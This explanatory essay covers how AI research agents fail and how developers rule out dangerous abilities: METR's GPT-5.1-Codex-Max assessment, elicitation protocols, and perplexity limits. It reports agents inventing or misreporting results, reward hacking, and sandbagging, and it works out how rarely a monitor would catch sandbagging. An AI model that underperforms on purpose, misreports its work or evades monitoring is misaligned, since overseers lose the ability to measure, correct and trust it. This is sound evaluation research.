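Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The trouble came later, and Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to sort it into five failure modes:

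| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | The Personas agent fine-tuned models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting typical words |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When AI reviewers attacked the basis of a claim, the agents narrowed it and added caveats instead of designing a better test |
| Too little backtracking | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, with over 100 hours left |
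| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit |

### How much two rejections prove

Statistically, two rejections prove little. Before the experiment, 12 coauthors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median answer was 30%. If each paper had a 30% chance, both would fail 49% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above 78%.

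The earlier formula for how much a failure counts can include the quality of the setup. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has the ability, and that an agent with the ability would succeed on 50% of such questions in this setup. Such an agent would succeed at least once in two tries 75% of the time, so two failures lower the probability that the agent has the ability to 20%. If a poor setup cut the success rate of an agent with the ability to 20%, the same two failures would lower that probability only to 39%.

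This calculation leaves out the evidence in the scores and logs. Both papers were far from acceptance, and both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. Bad luck is therefore a less likely explanation than if both papers had narrowly missed, and there is less reason to think a few more runs might succeed. However, a poor setup could have caused the same failure twice.

### Whether the setup held the agents back

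Kirgis and colleagues put much more work into elicitation here than in the iPhone experiment. They first ran both questions with reasoning turned off, then read the logs and revised the scaffold. They also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the scaffold, but it had little success because it made broad changes based on single examples. Turning reasoning on improved the literature reviews and the writing. The maximum setting often caused timeouts, so they used a lower one for the main runs, and the best reasoning setting remains untested.

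OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The team's workaround restarted the agent with a short summary, so the agent lost some of its context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Lost context is an obvious possible cause of forgotten instructions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, since both papers were poor, but two runs on different questions are too few to tell.

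A reader made this point more broadly in a reply to the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The reader argued that pacing a project, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Two-thirds of the surveyed coauthors had also said that a better scaffold might fix a failure.

To test this, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it again made no novel contribution. It had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

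The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone explains the failures. It doesn't show how Opus 4.8 would have done in Claude Code, because the team changed the model and the scaffold together. The team also spent less time refining the Codex setup, and it reused nearly all the instructions, so any flaw in them would affect both runs. One possible flaw is that the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worthwhile. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim.

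The Opus papers would probably have failed even with more time, since neither agent used the money it had. More money might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only begun to scale up a candidate solution when most of its budget was gone. It is also unclear what a person could do in six days, because the original research took months and far more computing, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and deadline. If a good researcher also failed, the agents' failure would be stronger evidence that the deadline was too short than that agents can't do this kind of research.

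The study also did not cover the strongest model of its time. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the results do not show what Anthropic's own staff could do with an unrestricted version.

### Judges who had their own answer

The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote in his notes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this side comment out of a review. Such a comparison might have led the judges to underrate an agent that found a different but valid approach. The judges were also coauthors of the study, and one member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, had helped write the TabPFN paper.

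But the main objections don't depend on the judges' preferred solutions. A circular measure and a universal claim based on a few attempts are flaws whatever method the reader favors. The agents' own AI referee, which had no solution to defend, called the Personas traits "hand-picked" and objected that six failed statistics could not show that the TabPFN problem had no solution. Bias could have lowered the papers' scores by a point or so, but it is unlikely to have lowered the scores of good papers to 1 and 2.

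Bias is a bigger worry for the choice of questions and the explanation of the failures. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team recruited collaborators with other views, published the coauthors' predictions, and wants committed opponents on future teams. Some coauthors reject the diagnosis of poor creativity and think the agents settled on a conclusion early and couldn't abandon it. The essay's title makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports, though its text calls the findings tentative.

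Two questions are also a small sample of AI research. Both required original work at the level of a top conference. Agents might do better on incremental questions, and nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended work.

### Which failures a better setup could fix

Instruction drift looks like the easiest failure to fix. A short program can reject a paper that is over nine pages, and the scaffold can stop the agent from continuing until it has used its outside review. These failures are spurious by METR's test of whether an attentive person without expertise could catch the mistake.

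Poor budgeting looks partly fixable. In the Codex run, the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with resources left. This ended the underspending but led to overspending. Separate budgets for exploration, main experiments and writing might work better.

It is less clear why the agents failed to backtrack. They could start subagents with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to begin again. To test this, a scaffold could force a fresh start every day and have a referee choose the most promising line of work. If the papers improved, that would mean the model already had the ability but didn't tend to use it unprompted.

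Judgment and creativity seem hardest to supply from outside the agent. More time to explore won't help an agent that trusts weak evidence. After the pilots, the team told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had done enough, but the Personas agent still settled on a method after five hours.

The AI referee is somewhat promising because it identified many of the problems that the human experts did. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. It also never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. All the drafts were bad, so this doesn't show whether it can recognize a good one, but testing it on human-written papers of known quality would.

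A small intervention could help show whether the TabPFN agent failed because of poor judgment or because it lacked other skills. When the agent gave up on its six approaches, a researcher could tell it that the evidence was too weak and have it start again with real data. If it then wrote a good paper, its main weakness would be judging when to change course. If it failed again, its weaknesses would extend beyond that judgment.

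### Results with newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test that addresses several of these doubts. Ten scientists, most linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each one, nearly all in their developers' own scaffolds. The agents had no time limit, and the software relaunched them up to five times if their work was incomplete.

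None of the 135 papers met every condition. That standard is extremely strict, because one missing log file is enough to fail, and 128 papers lacked adequate files or records. The partial scores are more informative:

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met | Papers meeting at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
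| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 4 of 15 |

Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers, is far behind Opus 5.5, so a judgment about "agents" based on the July study was out of date by October. But the improvement was not steady. Opus 5, which came between the two, met 67% of the research conditions but only 60% of the integrity conditions, fewer than Opus 4.8 met. GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain because that model also did the grading. It agreed with the scientists on all 41 of their comments about whether papers had met their goals, but those papers came from three other models.

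Some of the July failures recurred. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent backtracked too little in 34. In one of those, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the paper even after identifying that its method had missed its targets. An agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. This fits the view that more time would not have fixed the Opus papers, but the evidence is weak because harder questions may take longer.

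The two studies had different results on honesty. In the July study, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the main agents caught all five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results. In the October test, all 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity check, and 12 contained numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The July agents had explicit instructions to double-check their subagents, which may have helped. The October check was also stricter and more systematic, so the July team may have missed some errors.

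Scientists gave the October agents their research directions, so the test is weak evidence of whether agents can find good questions themselves. The evidence on that is weaker. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), also from October, AI reviewers rated an agent's five papers as favorable or borderline for a workshop but low in novelty, and nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), from November, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents were good at finding errors when they ran the code but had few new ideas. About two-thirds of them ran on Claude models, so they are not an independent sample of what all models can do.

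At least one kind of scientific judgment seems to be improving. Clark, in the newsletter Import AI, describes a test in which agents rely on a simulator that may have its physics wrong. Some versions of the simulator leave out part of the physics, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are the only models that handle those reliably on default settings. The Claude 5.5 models succeed only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models fail. The July agents failed at something similar when they trusted small, artificial datasets, but noticing a bad simulator is easier to grade and far short of writing a good paper. Rerunning the two July questions with these models would be a more direct test, as long as the agents can't read the Personas paper, which is now online.

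## Ruling out a dangerous ability before release

Kirgis and colleagues could report that two papers were rejected and leave open whether a better setup would have got them accepted. A developer about to release a model has to reach a conclusion, and usually wants to show that the model can't do something dangerous. The evidence for this is mostly tasks the model failed. In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wrote down each step from the test results to a conclusion of low risk, so readers can see where such an argument is weak.

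### From a measured horizon to low risk

METR considered the danger of AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster and the danger of "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the money and computers it needs to run on its own and evades attempts to shut it down. METR did not cover misuse, such as help with weapons. Both dangers could arise inside OpenAI before any public release, so METR asked how capable this model was and how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months.

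| Step | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) |
| Worst-case projection for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Limit that allows for other ways of projecting | 20 hours |
| Needed for either danger, in METR's judgment | More than 20 hours |

To make the projection, METR resampled its data at random many times. From each sample, it estimated the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing. METR then extended the horizon at that rate, starting 60 days early because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. If horizons double every four months, the early start adds about 40%. For each date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results. The resulting projection for April is about five times the measured horizon.

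The last step depends on judgment. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half the time at tasks of that length, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and its 80% horizon would be only about five hours. METR argued that a tenfold speed-up requires agents to work with almost no human review, because checking code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its tasks. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

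Good elicitation matters most in the first step, because the later figures scale with the measured horizon. If METR had under-elicited every model by the same factor, the growth rate would be right but all the horizons would be too short. The corrected projection would stay under 20 hours only if that factor were below about 1.5.

METR's checks show that a factor of this size is plausible. Leaving out seven tasks that were broken or unclear raised the horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. Scaling the projection by the same amount gives about 17 hours. Also counting 14 runs with clear reward hacking as successes raised the measured horizon to 5 hours 15 minutes, which scales to roughly 26 hours. METR had good reason to reject those runs, and it considered even the longer horizon far from concerning. Its 20-hour figure was therefore a cautious estimate rather than a sharp line between safe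 and dangerous.

Other checks were more reassuring. The model did worse with Codex than with METR's own scaffold, and tokens beyond 5 million per attempt helped little. The model and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts at two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours.

METR had to rely on OpenAI for some of the evidence. The company assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI also had to approve the published report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the assessment as formal oversight.

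Later results suggest that the margin was smaller than it looked. METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview in May. These results don't test the projection directly, because it covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since revised its tasks. But they are close to the worst case projected for OpenAI's models in the same months. METR had warned that a breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing could break the trend.

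### Turning the best result into a limit

METR set out the general form of an argument for ruling out a dangerous ability in a 2024 protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities. The evaluator measures a model's horizon, raises it to allow for later elicitation and training, and compares the adjusted figure with a danger threshold. Suppose the measured horizon is two hours, better elicitation could double it, and the next training run could double it again. The adjusted horizon is then eight hours, and a threshold of 20 hours is 2.5 times that.

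The score's confidence interval must also fall below the threshold. If a developer wants 95% confidence and the interval includes the threshold, the protocol calls for more runs or for treating the model as dangerous. Under the protocol, elicitation is adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. This standard is useful because an evaluator can test it by giving the model to another team.

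The protocol also included a very conservative rule. If the horizon was below one hour, METR thought a catastrophe was unlikely even after a fourfold increase in effective training compute. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well past one hour, though METR had changed its formula for the horizon in the meantime. The protocol recommended that developers who cross a conservative threshold should, in many cases, pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions, but METR warned that they might design the new tests to get the result they want.

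How much effort evaluators should put into eliciting an ability depends on what they are trying to limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between bounding what people could get from a model and bounding what the model might do unprompted. For the first, evaluators can compare their own labor and skill with those of potential attackers. If 100 skilled full-time contractors can't get a model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning about misuse in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

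The contractors' failure is evidence only about the methods available at the time. If someone publishes a better scaffold a month later, the developer can repeat the test. It can also add safeguards if it has kept the model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has already released. Before releasing weights, a developer would therefore need contractors who could match the whole research community, including people who invent new methods years later.

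The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among leading AI developers, recommends matching elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's abilities) to the resources of realistic attackers. Developers may use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and train it further on the ability they are worried about. Otherwise, evaluators could mistake a refusal for an inability, and attackers can often remove refusals with a clever prompt or cheap training. Developers may also add a safety margin in case elicitation techniques improve, or give a result an expiry date.

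In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* turned this work into a checklist for the institute's staff. Staff choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the material they use to improve the agent. They fix obvious failures and try to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. They report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. The experiments can also represent attackers with different skills and computing budgets.

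The AI Security Institute acknowledges that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A prompt that worked best for one model may therefore work poorly for the next. The institute also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. METR's one-hour rule allowed for a fourfold increase, so poor elicitation alone could use up the whole margin.

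### When a model underperforms on purpose

Skilled testers may still be misled if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the main difficulty in setting an upper limit on what a model might do unprompted. Redwood Research also lists innocent causes of underperformance, such as a learned reluctance to do harmful tasks. Training a model to help with every request should remove a general reluctance, because the reluctance will show up during that training, but it may not remove sandbagging that is limited to a handful of important tests.

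A developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely if the model can't work out how to do it, if its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and if it fails hard tasks more often than easy ones. Deliberately doing badly on only a few tasks would make the model's results look odd, and doing badly on many would mean working against all the engineers who are trying to improve it. This argument is weakest for unfamiliar abilities, because nobody knows what a normal score would be.

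The alternative is to train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks and puts five at random in each group. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task lands in the test group, where the training may not correct the sandbagging. The training also has to reward better work than the model has shown, which is difficult when no human would use the best strategy. On METR's research tasks, for example, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them to imitate people could make them worse.

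METR used several of these arguments for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's scores were on trend, and OpenAI's scaling predictions pointed to the same level of ability. METR also examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An AI monitor checked 51 of them and flagged seven for sandbagging, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples.

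The size of the sample limits what this check can show. If a model sandbags in a share f of its runs and the monitor catches 79% of those, the chance that it catches none in 51 runs is

(1 − 0.79f)^51.

This is 13% when f is 5%, but 67% when f is 1%. The calculation also assumes that the model's written reasoning reveals the sandbagging as clearly as the artificial examples did. METR thought its tests were probably fairly easy for the model to recognize, but called its evidence on this point weak.

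### Comparing a new model with a safe one

Ranking is useful here. A developer can compare a new model with one that it has already judged safe, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "relative capability assessment". If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, it probably adds little risk. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, it needs similar safeguards for the same conclusion to hold.

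Comparing a new model with an earlier one spares evaluators from having to find the new model's capability ceiling or decide what score would be dangerous. Some errors also cancel out. The seven faulty tasks in METR's assessment lowered the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about the same amount, so the comparison between the two models was more robust than either horizon.

But errors cancel only when they affect both models equally. Suppose model X from the earlier example is in safe use and Y is new. Y scores five points lower than X on the shared scaffold, so it appears to add no risk, but its best score is 20 points higher than X's. The developer therefore has to compare the models' best results after similar elicitation, and should worry most about eliciting too little from the new model. Eliciting too little from the old one would at worst lead to unnecessary testing.

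X's five-point lead could also be due to chance. If each model made one attempt at each of 100 tasks and we treat all the results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 19 points in X's favor to 9 points in Y's. A developer who wants to rule out that Y is more capable needs the whole interval to favor X, and finding no significant difference isn't enough.

The inference also fails when the new model has a different kind of ability. A model that can operate a computer might remove an obstacle for attackers even though it scores lower on general knowledge. Saturated benchmarks can make a better model look equal to an old one. Small, acceptable gains can also add up. If each of five releases scores four points above the last, the fifth is 20 points above the model the developer originally judged safe. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large a gain, or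 how much elapsed time, triggers a fuller assessment.

A model that beats all its predecessors can't pass a relative assessment. For such models, the Frontier Model Forum describes tests of "bottlenecks", the skills experts believe an attack requires. If novices remain far below expert level at one of these skills even with the model's help, that could be enough to rule out the attack. But experts may pick the wrong skill, or attackers may combine two models with complementary strengths. Developers can also simulate much of an attack, for instance by comparing how well novices complete safe laboratory tasks with and without the model. This requires fewer assumptions but takes far more time and money.

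### Running out of tests that models fail

A benchmark can rule out an ability only while models still fail it. Early in 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity argued that such benchmarks were becoming scarce. Anthropic's tests had shown that earlier models were below ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stronger protections. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

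New benchmarks are expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost over $1 million. The researcher predicted that by mid-2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models. A few months later, METR failed to set an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5, which fits this prediction.

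The alternatives all have drawbacks. Studies of how much AI helps people can take months, by which time the model may be out of date. Outside forecasters may lack crucial information, and outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Independent assessors with access to internal information could help if the public trusts them. The researcher also raised the more basic problem that no correct test will show that models are safe if they become dangerous.

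Developers have partly shifted from testing whether a model has an ability to tracking how AI is changing their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures. These measures don't depend on finding tasks that models fail. But they detect an ability only once the company has started to use it, so they are better at showing that a danger is close than at ruling one out.

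Anthropic also tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score used in *Frontier Lag*. It began doing so in its safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It can compare two models even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark. The score helps show whether a new model is ahead of the trend, but not which dangerous tasks it can do.

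### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that can be applied without testing models on agent tasks. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should use how well models predict text to compare them and set shared safety standards.

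Perplexity measures the skill. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a text, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and its perplexity is e^L. For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8. Lower is better. Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving as an assistant.

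The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's main test data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become more aware of being tested. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

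Loss depends on the pretrained model and the text, so an evaluator who uses it to rule out abilities doesn't have to choose a scaffold or a token budget and can't run out of tasks. A limit based on loss could also cover abilities that nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the measure on November 30 as part of a call for shared limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

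Even comparing the losses of two companies' models is difficult, because the models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 2.77. Another splits the word into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the second model's loss per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would largely solve it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could create a shared test set fairly easily.

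In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the proposal on December 4 and published the company's loss curve, but objected that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

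This is a strong objection to using loss as the only limit. Pachocki had already named progress outside pretraining as a weakness and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. It is less clear how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to them, especially since developers under a limit would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

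Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to real text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to inspect the training methods and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, in which case the limit would still depend on elicitation.

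Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods and use them all at once if the limit were lifted. They still favor adopting the limit because it would gain time and others could improve the standard later.

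Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to the abilities a safety team needs to limit, but they are harder to measure because a score for the finished model again depends on elicitation. Evading monitoring is the hardest to measure, since a model that is good at it may also be good at hiding that ability from its testers.
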